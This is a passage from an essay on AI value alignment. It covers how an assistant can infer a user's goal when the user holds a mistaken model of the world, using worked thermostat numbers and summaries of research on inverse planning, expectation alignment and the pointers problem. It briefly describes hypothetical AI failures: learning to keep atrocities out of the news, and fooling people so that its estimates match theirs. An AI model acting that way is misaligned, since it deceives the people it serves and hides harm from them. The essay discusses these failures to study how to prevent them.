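| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

So Putnam's answer, "is not", was a minority view for all three. When the thing also looked different, between 69 and 81 percent of people chose "is not". In a follow-up with 182 people, those who read about a lookalike rated the two halves of the long answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.7 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.4 for "there's a sense in which it is not", both slightly above the midpoint of 4. Some people may have chosen the long answer because they were unsure, just as they might say that a man of medium height is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense. Tobia and colleagues consider this possibility and do not claim to have ruled it out.

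Their other experiments are more useful for interpreting requests because they varied the reason for asking. One group read about a university rule that students must receive water for a practical test, and another read about a town rule against making home pools of water without approval. People more readily counted the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule, and similar rules produced the same pattern for gold and tigers. The pattern also appeared with a more realistic example, a genetically modified salmon that looks and tastes like any other. People more readily called it salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about laboratory testing. Graduate students at elite American universities showed the same effect as people recruited online, so a lack of education is unlikely to explain it. The effects were small, though, with context accounting for roughly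 4 to 7 percent of the variation in people's answers in each experiment.

Together, these experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that people always defer to science about what a word covers, or with the idea that they care only about how things look and what they are for. The same person may use the word in both ways, and their purpose at the time has some influence on which way they use it.

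### Tomatoes in court

Courts sometimes have to choose between expert and everyday meanings. In the 1880s, the United States charged a 10 percent tax on imported vegetables. As Smithsonian magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893* recounts, the Nix family argued that they didn't owe the tax on their tomatoes because a tomato is a fruit. Edward Hedden, who collected the tax at the port of New York, charged them anyway, and they sued.

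In *Nix v. Hedden* (1889), the trial judge in the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York directed the jury to find for Hedden because the popular meaning of "vegetable" covers tomatoes. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). The justices accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But they reasoned that people grow all of these in kitchen gardens, eat them with the main part of dinner, not as dessert, and call them vegetables in common speech.

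Before the justices applied the ordinary meaning of "fruit" and "vegetable", they asked whether the words had acquired a special meaning in trade that could have taken priority. The only witnesses said that they had not. The court did not survey how people used the words, because it assumed that judges already know the ordinary meaning. Its decision is therefore better evidence of how to choose between two meanings than of what most people had in mind.

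The tomato case also differs from the arthritis case in that nobody was wrong about tomatoes. The Nixes, the customs collector and a botanist could agree on every fact about how a tomato grows and how people eat it. The everyday concept of fruit groups foods by their place in a meal, while the botanical concept groups parts of plants by their function in the plant. A cook who learns that a tomato is botanically a fruit therefore has no reason to serve it differently.

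### Two requests

A user might send an assistant a photograph and ask, "Is this mole cancer?", or might say, "Buy vegetables for a salad."

The user with the mole may think that cancer always hurts. An assistant that shared this conception would say the painless mole is nothing to worry about. But the user is asking whether they have the disease that doctors diagnose and treat, not whether the mole fits their own idea of it, so the assistant should use the medical concept. Since a photograph can't show for certain whether the mole is cancerous, the assistant should probably tell the user to have a doctor look at it, and mention that cancerous moles can be painless.

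A user who asks an assistant to buy vegetables for a salad wants what a cook would call vegetables and would be annoyed to receive anything else. An assistant that insisted on the botanical definition would leave out the tomatoes and cucumbers. One that bought them but first explained that they are fruits would do less harm, although the user would have to read an irrelevant correction.

An assistant will get the mole wrong if it always adopts its user's own concept, and the salad wrong if it always substitutes the expert's. The court's rule of using the ordinary meaning unless there is evidence of a special one can get both right if Putnam is correct, because the ordinary meaning of "cancer" then already leaves it to doctors to say what counts. Lay people use the word expecting that somebody can check whether it applies, but they don't expect this for salad vegetables.

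The salad example also fits awkwardly with the modeling requirement as stated, which has the assistant think in better concepts while it represents the user's. Although the botanical concept is better for predicting where a plant's seeds are, the kitchen concept is better for predicting what will go with lettuce. To shop well, the assistant has to sort food by the kitchen concept, so it is hard to say that it represents the concept without using it. It can do this without forgetting any botany, as botanists do when they buy tomatoes for salads.

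### Evidence in a conversation

The purpose of a request is often enough to show which concept the user wants. "Which of these are fruits?" calls for one answer when the user is doing biology homework and another when they are making a fruit salad. Someone who asks for gold jewelry probably wants the metal, while someone who asks for a gold crown for the school play probably wants the color. The salmon experiment suggests that people make similar adjustments, but its effects were small, which is a reason not to assume that everyone in a given setting means the same thing.

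An assistant can also consider whose verdict the user would accept. The user with the mole would presumably accept a laboratory's finding over their own impression, but no laboratory finding about tomatoes would change the shopping list. When the answer is unclear, the assistant can ask. For example, if a user wants to know whether a ring is "really gold", it can ask whether gold plating would satisfy them. Words like "really" and "technically" are useful hints, but a person may say "really" just for emphasis.

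A user's response to a correction is better evidence still, as long as the assistant considers what the user does as well as which word they use. Burge's patient could tell the doctor "then it isn't arthritis" and mean only that he will call it something else. If he also stops taking his arthritis pills for the thigh and asks for another diagnosis, he was probably relying on the doctor's concept all along. If a shopper replies "fine, they're fruits, but I still want them", the assistant has learned that the botanical classification was never relevant to the request.

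To get evidence from such corrections, the assistant has to interrupt the user. It could buy the tomatoes for the salad without interrupting, since a wrong guess would waste very little. With the mole, a wrong guess could delay treatment, so even a small chance that the user has misunderstood what cancer is would justify bringing it up. Even then, some users who ask about "cancer" will distrust doctors and reject any diagnosis that conflicts with their own idea of it. The assistant should still tell them what a doctor would look for, but it can't count on a correction to change what they want.

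## Inferring a goal through the user's mistaken model

When the user in the cold room says "set it to 30", "it" clearly means the thermostat, and 30 is a number on the dial. But the assistant doesn't know why the user wants that setting, so it has to infer a goal that could have led to the request.

### Planning in reverse

Planning starts with a goal and arrives at something to do. Inverse planning starts with what somebody did or said and asks which goals would have led them to it. An assistant that uses this method gives every possible goal a prior probability, which is how likely the goal seemed before the person acted. It multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability that somebody with that goal would have acted as this person did. After scaling the results to add up to 1, it has a posterior probability for each goal:

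P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

To get the likelihoods, the assistant needs an assumption about how people choose. Researchers commonly assume that people choose better actions more often but not always, with the probability of an action *a* proportional to exp(β *Q*(*a*)). Here *Q*(*a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably they pick the best action.

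*Q* depends on what each action leads to. Most methods work this out from how the world really behaves, which is fine if the user knows how it behaves. But a user with a mistaken model chooses actions that look good in that model, so the assistant should use the user's model to compute *Q*. It still needs its own, better model to decide what to do once it has some idea of the goal.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that makes this kind of inference about people walking to lunch on a simple map. In one case, a walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. An observer who assumes the walker knew the shop was closed has to find another reason for the route. If the walker may not have known, a simple explanation is that they wanted noodles. The program estimates together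 what the walker likes, which places they believe are open, and how easily they give in to temptation.

Evans and his co-authors asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words and sorted the answers into four kinds. The same three kinds ranked highest among people and in the program's ratings. This is a lenient test because there are only four kinds, but it suggests that people readily explain odd behavior by false beliefs.

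### The thermostat request in numbers

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of model can matter. Suppose that before hearing the request, the assistant thinks there is a 95 percent chance the user wants to warm the room to 21 degrees soon and a 5 percent chance they want it to reach 30.

Someone who wants 30 degrees will probably say "set it to 30" whichever theory of the thermostat they hold, so the likelihood of that request is 0.9. Someone who wants 21 degrees would hardly ever say it if they hold the feedback theory, perhaps 1 time in 100. If they hold the valve theory, they might well say it to get more heat, so the likelihood is 0.6.

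An assistant that assumes its user holds the feedback theory multiplies each goal's prior probability by the likelihood of the request, which gives 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for 21 degrees and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for 30 degrees. The probability that the user wants 21 degrees is then 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.045), or about 17 percent. If the assistant instead gives the two theories equal chances, the likelihood that somebody who wants 21 degrees would make the request is the average of 0.01 and 0.6, and the probability that the user wants 21 degrees rises to about 87 percent.

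| User's theory, according to the assistant | Likelihood if the goal is 21 soon | Likelihood if the goal is 30 | Probability that the goal is 21 soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback theory | 0.01 | 0.9 | 17% |
| Valve theory | 0.6 | 0.9 | 93% |
| Either, with equal chances | 0.305 | 0.9 | 87% |

The first assistant started out nearly sure of the right goal, then rejected it because of what it knew about engineering. It reasoned that nobody who understands thermostats would ask for 30 degrees to get 21, which is true but doesn't apply to a user who doesn't understand them.

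Kempton estimates that between a quarter and a half of people use the valve theory, so an equal split between the theories is at the top of that range. If only a quarter use it, the probability that the user wants 21 degrees is still 77 percent. That probability falls below one half only if the assistant thinks that fewer than about 6 percent of people hold the valve theory. The assistant therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of how common the mistake is, as long as it knows that the mistake isn't rare.

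The assistant can also use the request to infer what the user believes. If it initially thought the user was equally likely to hold either theory, it should now think there is about a 92 percent chance that the user holds the valve theory, because valve theorists make this request far more often. It can use this estimate the next time the user makes a request, such as asking to have the house warm by six.

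### A bakery behind a locked block

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, the paper with the pedestrian in the bike lane, gives the general form of this calculation. Rane and colleagues write *R* for the reward the person is pursuing and *T* for the real dynamics, meaning what each action actually leads to. The person plans with a construal of those dynamics, *T*′, which may leave things out. After seeing a sequence of actions ζ, the observer infers the reward and the construal together:

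P(*R*, *T*′ | ζ) = P(ζ | *R*, *T*′) P(*R*, *T*′) / P(ζ)

The likelihood P(ζ | *R*, *T*′) is the probability that someone planning with *T*′ would have taken those actions. An ordinary observer uses *T* instead of *T*′ and infers only *R*.

They also give a limit on how much this can cost, which they take from earlier work by Viano and colleagues. It compares two learners, one that assumes the person plans with *T* and one that takes the construal into account. On the real task, the total rewards they earn can differ by at most

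γ *R*max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖*T* − *T*′‖₁

*R*max is the size of the largest possible reward. The last term measures how much the two models' predictions differ for the action on which they differ most. It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. For somebody who cares about the distant future, γ is close to 1 and the limit becomes very large. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

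An observer can do well even when the limit is high, because the person may be wrong about a street they would never use. With γ at 0.9, two plans can differ by at most 20 times the largest reward, but the formula gives a limit above that possible maximum once the mismatch exceeds about 0.22. The formula is more informative for small mismatches, where the limit on the damage grows in proportion to the mismatch and much faster than in proportion to how far ahead the person plans.

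To find out whether the damage occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues imagined a woman called Alice who wants coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She doesn't know that some of the buildings are unlocked and that she could walk through them, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. Anyone who assumes she does know will conclude that she prefers fast food.

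They turned this story into three small grid maps, with blocks for the buildings and lighter squares, or notches, for the ways through. Four simulated walkers crossed each map. Two knew about the notches and two did not, and in each pair one preferred the near goal (the bakery) and the other the far one. The hard case was the walker who preferred the bakery but didn't know about the notches. This walker reached the bakery on only one of the three maps, and an observer that inferred only the reward confidently inferred that it preferred the other goal. The joint observer correctly inferred a preference for the bakery, and it did about as well as the reward-only observer on walkers who knew about the notches.

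A hundred people then watched the same walks and judged what each walker knew and preferred. In the hard case, 70 percent got the preference right, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three. Their judgments correlated at 0.970 with the joint observer's and at 0.757 with the reward-only observer's. Each correlation rests on only four data points, so the difference may come almost entirely from the hard case. The instructions also told people that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that every walker would go to their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The study therefore shows that most people can make the inference once they know what to look for, though they may not think of it unprompted.

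As with the bike lane, the successful observer models the person's map and keeps its own, even though the paper argues for "concept alignment" and describes the result as a shared conceptual framework. Someone who favors the sharing requirement could correctly point out that the observer has to plan a route on Alice's map to see where she would go, and that it thinks in her concepts while doing so. But it uses her map only for that planning. If Alice asked it the way to the bakery, it could direct her through an unlocked building, which an observer with only her map could not do.

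### Instructions that only work in the user's model

Alice was walking to get coffee for herself. Someone who instead instructs another agent has to predict how that agent will carry out the instruction, and can be wrong about the agent as well as about the world. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies the case where the instruction is a reward function, a rule that gives the agent points for what it does.

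In Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework, the user starts with expectations about which states the agent will visit. Each expectation names a set of states and sets a bound on how often the agent may visit them. "Never go there" means a frequency of zero, and "get there at some point" means a frequency above zero. The user then picks a reward function that would make the agent meet all these expectations if the world and the agent worked as the user believes. They call such a reward function *human-sufficient*. The reward function is *misspecified* if at least one of the plans that earn the most reward in the agent's correct model breaks an expectation. A plan is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all the expectations in the agent's model, regardless of how much reward it earns.

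A reward function can be both human-sufficient and misspecified. In the paper's example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches. Any reward function that satisfies the supervisor must favor the switch the supervisor believes is safe, so it will send the agent to the unsafe state. A reward function that favors the right switch would look wrong to the supervisor, who would expect it to lead to the unsafe state. The paper's first theorem generalizes this example and states that in some cases no reward function is right in both the user's model and the agent's.

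The example depends on the supervisor being able to reward only switch presses. The agent earns points for taking an action in a state, and it takes no actions once it reaches an end state. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, that reward would work in both models. But users often don't phrase their requests in terms of the outcome they want. "Set it to 30" is about a dial, much as the supervisor's reward is about switches. And even if some reward would work in both models, the user can only check it against their own model, where it may look no better than several others that would fail.

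The supervisor's expectations apply in both models because they aren't about switches. The supervisor and the agent mean the same thing by "end up safe" and disagree only about how to get there. The reward function combines that wish with the supervisor's mistake, and the agent can separate the two if it knows what the mistake is.

The user in the cold room expects to be comfortable soon and not too hot later. Because the user holds the valve theory, they ask the assistant to "set it to 30". An assistant that uses the engineer's theory can infer these expectations from the request and meet them by other means, such as turning the dial to 21 now and starting earlier tomorrow. It can't meet the user's expectation of faster heating. Mechergui and Sreedharan want an agent to recognize when an expectation can't be met, and the natural response is to tell the user.

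All this assumes that the two models describe the same states, or at least that each of the agent's states corresponds to one of the user's. Room temperatures easily meet this condition.

### Finding out what the user expects

Mechergui and Sreedharan also designed a procedure for inferring a user's expectations from a reward function. It covers states the user wants the agent to reach or avoid, and it assumes that the agent already knows the user's model. The agent first finds every plan that would earn the most reward in that model. If any of these plans enters a state, the user can't object to that state, since otherwise they would have chosen a different reward. The states the user wants the agent to avoid must therefore be among those that none of the plans enter, and the states the user expects it to reach must be among those that all of the plans enter.

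The agent then looks for a plan in its own model that reaches every state the user might be counting on and avoids every state the user might object to. If it finds one, it can proceed without asking the user anything. If not, it asks whether it needs to avoid or visit particular states that stand in the way, crosses off states according to the answers, and tries again.

The researchers tested this on five kinds of grid world in which the user was wrong about something, such as the position of obstacles or the existence of a moving walkway. The agent asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of the grid. On the largest grids, which had more than 120 squares, it needed less than four minutes on average. By design, it never broke an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as evidence about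 a single true reward, was much faster but broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Another method that asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

The comparison with inverse reward design partly measures the effect of asking questions, because that method cannot ask the user any. No user took part. The program looked up the answers, so they were always correct, and it had the user's model from the start. A real assistant would have to infer that model, and its user might not know whether a given state matters.

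Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, drop the assumption that the agent knows the user's model and instead give it a set of models the user might have. In their example, a tourist asks for a plan to get to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the center. They may be looking forward to this but see no reason to mention it, because every route they can imagine goes that way. An agent that sends them by metro gets them to the museum but may spoil the trip.

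Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. A bottleneck in the user's model may be something the user wants but hasn't mentioned, so the agent collects the bottlenecks from all the models the user might have. It then plans a route that includes as many as it needs to, and asks the user about those it can't include. It asks first about bottlenecks it can't reach at all, because a single "yes" shows that it can't give the user everything they want.

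On the smallest grids, an agent that chose its questions carefully asked 22 to 41 percent fewer than one that asked about every bottleneck. On 8-by-8 grids of three kinds, the average fell from 11.6 questions to 3.2, although the agent needed about five minutes to prepare. The savings on medium-sized grids were smaller and only marginally significant, and each configuration had just three runs. A program again answered the questions. The researchers' reason to expect real users to cope is that people can often recognize something they want when somebody mentions it, even if they would never have listed it themselves.

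### The same behavior from different beliefs and goals

Every method so far explains behavior by a combination of beliefs and goals, and different combinations can produce the same behavior. A user who wants the room colder and believes that higher settings cool it also says "set it to 30".

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this objection. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior. The person may want nothing and simply behave this way, may want at every moment to do exactly what they are doing, or may hate everything they do and be perfectly bad at getting what they want. More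 observation won't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the absurd explanations are very simple, since each needs little more than a description of the behavior. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length. So the explanation that somebody wants to be cold and fairly reliably fails to get cold is about as simple as the sensible explanation that they want to be warm and are fairly good at getting warm.

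They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it must include a lot of detail about human bias. This claim is a conjecture with weaker support, since a sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behavior. But even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to choose between the sensible explanation and its reversal.

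Their poker example is closer to the problem of users with mistaken beliefs. A player has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, going by the odds, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better cards. Calling the bet is reasonable in either case, even though the two goals are opposite.

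Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly infer what others want and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and recommend finding a small set to build into machines. Inverse planning with a user model already includes the assumption that people do roughly what makes sense given what they believe. This rules out a person who is perfectly bad at getting what they want, but it allows both readings of the poker player, and it allows a user who thinks that 30 means cold.

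In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine when an observer with a wrong assumption about how people choose can still reliably infer a reward close to the true one. They treat two rewards as identical if they rank all courses of action in the same order. They found that a very mild error in the assumption can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that even slight errors about the dynamics can have the same effect, under all three of the assumptions about choice that researchers use most.

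This is a reason for an assistant not to assume that its user plans with the correct model. It is also a problem for assistants that try to estimate the user's model, because their estimates will be slightly wrong too. But the results concern the worst case, meaning what an observer can guarantee for every reward it considers possible. An observer that can exclude strange goals in advance may do much better, though it is hard to find good grounds for excluding them.

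### Assumptions from psychology

Research on how people think can give an observer reason to consider some mistaken models and ignore others. Rane and colleagues base their construals on a psychological theory that people save effort by leaving out details of a situation that don't seem worth the attention. On this theory, a person may overlook an unlocked door but is unlikely to believe that doors are edible.

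In the bakery experiment, the observer chose between only two models, both written by the researchers. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features and that a hand-written list would clearly be insufficient. Thermostats are a lucky case because Kempton's interviews supply a short list of theories and a rough idea of how common each one is. Nobody in those interviews thought that higher settings cool a house, so an assistant can give that belief a tiny prior probability and otherwise ignore it. No such study exists for most topics people ask about.

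People's explanations of behavior can show which assumptions they share. Evans and his co-authors showed 50 people a walker who ate at a donut store on two days and at a vegetarian cafe on one. On the cafe day, the walker took a long detour that avoided passing close to a donut store. The program gave a 59 percent probability that the walker really preferred the cafe and sometimes gave in to temptation, and 54 percent of the people agreed. With a margin of error of 7 points, this could easily be an even split. So people don't simply assume that others prefer what they choose most often, but here their shared assumptions left them divided.

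### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

An observer who already knows what somebody wants can attribute that person's odd behavior to their beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use this idea to build a program that first takes a person's actions in tasks with known goals and finds the dynamics under which those actions would have made the most sense. The program then uses those dynamics to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

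One known task isn't enough to infer the person's beliefs, because any behavior would fit the belief that every action leads straight to the goal. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain how the person pursues different goals, which rules out this explanation. In a simulated grid world, the program recovered accurate rewards from a user who had mixed up the movement buttons. A method that assumed the user understood the buttons failed, and one that tried to learn the beliefs and the rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning them separately.

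Reddy and colleagues also tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, so the program had nine tasks with known goals. Without help, the players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. From then on, whenever a player pressed a button, it worked out where the player would expect to go next in the slower game and fired whichever thrusters came closest to taking them there in the real one.

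With this help, players crashed far less and landed successfully far more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. The program had an accurate model of the game's physics and didn't need to correct the players' model. This is the most direct evidence that an assistant can serve people well through a mistaken model that it doesn't share.

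Still, the players may have known the game's speed and been unable to keep up, rather than believing the game was slow. Their actions would probably have looked much the same either way. The difference matters little for helping them land, but it would matter for an assistant explaining their mistake, because a player who understands the game but reacts too slowly doesn't need its physics explained. The learned models were also very small, with at most seven adjustable numbers, while a model of a user's beliefs about medicine or money would need many more.

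A household assistant can sometimes use the same approach. If it knows that a user wants the bedroom at 18 degrees every night, it can watch how they use the dial. A user who turns the dial to 18 and leaves it there probably holds the feedback theory. One who turns it far up and then down again probably doesn't, and the assistant can take this into account when the same user asks for 30.

### Words as evidence

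Users can also say what they want. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), an assistant treats an instruction as further evidence about the user's plan. It considers plans the user might have for the two of them, and a language model estimates how likely the user would be to give that instruction under each plan. The assistant multiplies this by the likelihood of the user's actions so far under the same plan. If a user asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, the assistant hands over the one that fits the door the user is walking toward.

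The assistant has to ignore its own behavior when inferring the person's goal. Otherwise it could conclude from its own inactivity that the goal requires no help. If it is still unsure, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it thinks possible. In tests on a key-and-door puzzle and in a simulated household, it inferred goals more accurately than methods that used only actions or took instructions literally. It also outperformed GPT-4V, a 2023 model that is now far behind the best, and came close to the judgments of human raters.

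But this assistant assumes that the person plans with the assistant's own model of the world. So, like an assistant that assumes the feedback theory, it would take a valve theorist's request for 30 degrees as evidence of a plan to reach 30. To avoid this, it would need to estimate how likely the words are given both the person's beliefs and their plan. *AutoToM* (2025) does this in a simple way, by giving a language model a possible belief and a possible goal and asking whether somebody with both would be likely to make a certain remark.

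A few more words from the user in the cold room would make the goal much clearer. "Set it to 30, I'm freezing" fits the goal of getting warm soon, while "set it to 30, the sheets are still wet" fits the goal of a very hot room.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also applies to what users say, because speaking is a kind of behavior. The user who wants to be cold might also always say the opposite of what they mean. To learn anything from a remark, an assistant has to assume that people mostly speak to make themselves understood. *AutoToM* makes an exception to this assumption by instructing the language model that somebody who wants to hinder others is likely to say things they don't believe. The assumption of cooperation seems safe for a user talking to their own assistant, and it is much weaker than the assumption that the user understands furnaces.

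### Which question to ask

An assistant that is still unsure can ask, but some questions won't distinguish the two goals. If it asks "Do you want the thermostat at 30?", both the valve theorist and the person with the wet sheets will say yes. If it asks "How warm would you like the room to be?", the valve theorist will say 21 and the other person 30. The second question works because it is about the outcome, which both theories describe in the same way, rather than the means, whose effect they disagree about. Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent asks about states for the same reason.

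Questions are a nuisance, so the assistant shouldn't ask when it is confident enough. Suppose that aiming for the wrong temperature is five times as bad as asking a question. The assistant should then ask whenever the less likely goal is more than 20 percent likely. If the user is equally likely to hold either theory, the probability that they want 30 degrees is 13 percent, so the assistant should aim for 21 without asking. If it thinks that only a quarter of people hold the valve theory, that probability is 23 percent, and it should ask.

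The assistant that assumes its user holds the feedback theory gives the user's real goal a probability of 17 percent. By the same rule, it heats the room to 30 without asking. One question would reveal its mistake, but it is too sure that the user understands thermostats to ask.

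## Lay concepts that match nothing in a better model

An assistant can ask its user "How warm would you like the room to be?" because both their models of the house include temperature. Some things people care about are harder to find in an expert's model, and some aren't there at all. A user might want their grandmother's ghost to be at peace, but an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts, so the assistant has nothing to check on or help.

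### The pointers problem

People can't observe another person's happiness directly and must infer it from things like smiles and tone of voice, so happiness is a latent variable in their model of the world. Even trees are latent variables in this sense, because the eye receives only light. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers whose happiness they can never check.

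If an AI tries to help someone by planning with that person's own model, it will predict as badly as the person does. If it plans with a better model, that model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on, and then those values may be undefined. Wentworth's example is somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist.

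An AI might try to avoid the problem by showing people pictures of possible futures and asking which they prefer. If one of these futures includes a genocide in a country that gets little attention, people may not notice it in the pictures, though they would object if they knew. If the few pictures that show mass graves come from news broadcasts, the AI may learn only to keep such things out of the news. It could instead describe its plans and ask people to rank them, but people would then have to predict the results with their own models. Somebody who lived before modern science could not have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

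The latent variables in a person's model of the world feel to that person like pointers to real things. The pointers problem is to say which things, if any, they point to. Wentworth thinks there is often an answer. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice them. But the concepts of a ghost and a perpetual motion machine probably point to nothing.

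The adjustable flow of heat that the valve theorist imagines doesn't exist either. Leaving it out of the assistant's model does not harm the user, because the user wanted it only as a way to get warm, and the engineer's model includes other ways. The happiness of ghosts is a harder case because the person wants it for its own sake.

### What the person would accept

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) describes a person whose whole community tries to please the ghosts of its ancestors. When this person explains why they should be honest, work hard or refrain from murdering their relatives, the explanation always involves the ghosts. This makes it harder to argue that the AI has nothing to worry about because, if there are no ghosts, there are no unhappy ghosts.

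If this person learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all their values and give up only the explanation. They might give up every value they had explained by ghosts and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might go through their values one at a time and try to work out which ones they would have had without believing in ghosts.

An assistant with a very good user model might predict which of these the person would do. But the person may not trust their first reaction and may want help thinking it through. Demski concludes that the right way to resolve such a case depends on the person's own standards for what counts as a good change of mind, so no general method of matching one model's concepts to another's can settle it for them.

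Demski applies the same idea to depression. People talk about it as a single condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that strongly reinforce one another. If people could not grasp this more detailed picture, and an AI had only the separate problems in its model, the AI should not try to convince people that their depression is gone. It also should not go back to their cruder model, because it would then treat them less effectively.

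People could still judge whether to rely on this AI. Demski imagines a psychiatrist with a research doctorate, a sound knowledge of philosophy and a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. Many people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed someone is. An AI could earn the same trust if people had good reason to believe its estimates tracked the truth. Demski makes truth the standard because an AI that aimed to match people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them.

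This works well for depression, where people already accept that a specialist may know better, as they do for cancer, but less well for ghosts. The person Demski describes might think that mediums are the real experts on ghosts, and an assistant that met that person's standards would have to report on how the ghosts were doing. Demski would probably answer that the assistant should meet the standards the person would hold after careful thought. If so, the assistant has to predict what the person would conclude from thinking they haven't done yet.

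A review published with Wentworth's post adds that people learn, so they must give some probability to many hypotheses about the world instead of holding one fixed model, and their values have to apply under each hypothesis. If a believer already has some idea of what would matter in a world without ghosts, the assistant can use that. The review outlines a way to apply the same values under every hypothesis by keeping a rough model fixed. Each more detailed hypothesis comes with a map from its states to states of the rough model, and the person's values apply to those rough states. Someone still has to choose the map for a hypothesis without ghosts, and Demski's believer doesn't know how to do that.

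### Carrying a goal into a new model

The same problem can arise when an agent revises its own model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, it finds that atoms are not clearly defined objects, and it may not know how to evaluate anything.

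De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a state of the old one and giving it that old state's value. If *U* is the agent's old measure of value and φ is the translation, the value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). When the translation is uncertain, the agent averages *U* over several old states.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction and chooses the pair that best allows each model to simulate the other. Suppose the agent translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. The answer should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will see.

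In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places to stand. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search program matches the old ends with the new ends and divides the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places. The right end keeps its value of 1 and everywhere else has a value of 0, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

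De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires the agent's senses and possible actions to stay the same. The corridor is an easy test because the two models are so similar. If the models differed more, the search would still return the best translation it could find, even if that translation was bad. Demski would prefer an AI that gracefully handles the lack of a good translation to one that uses the least bad one.

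### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a good translation. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice explains the connection between these parts with a latent variable *A*, and Bob with a latent variable *B*. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows *B* could work out *A*, whatever variable Bob uses.

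Both variables must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that they fully explain the connection. Once Alice knows *A*, learning about *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*)

Alice's variable must also satisfy redundancy, which means that either part of the world is enough to work it out:

*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A small sample from anywhere in the container is enough to measure it. Given the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one sample provides almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

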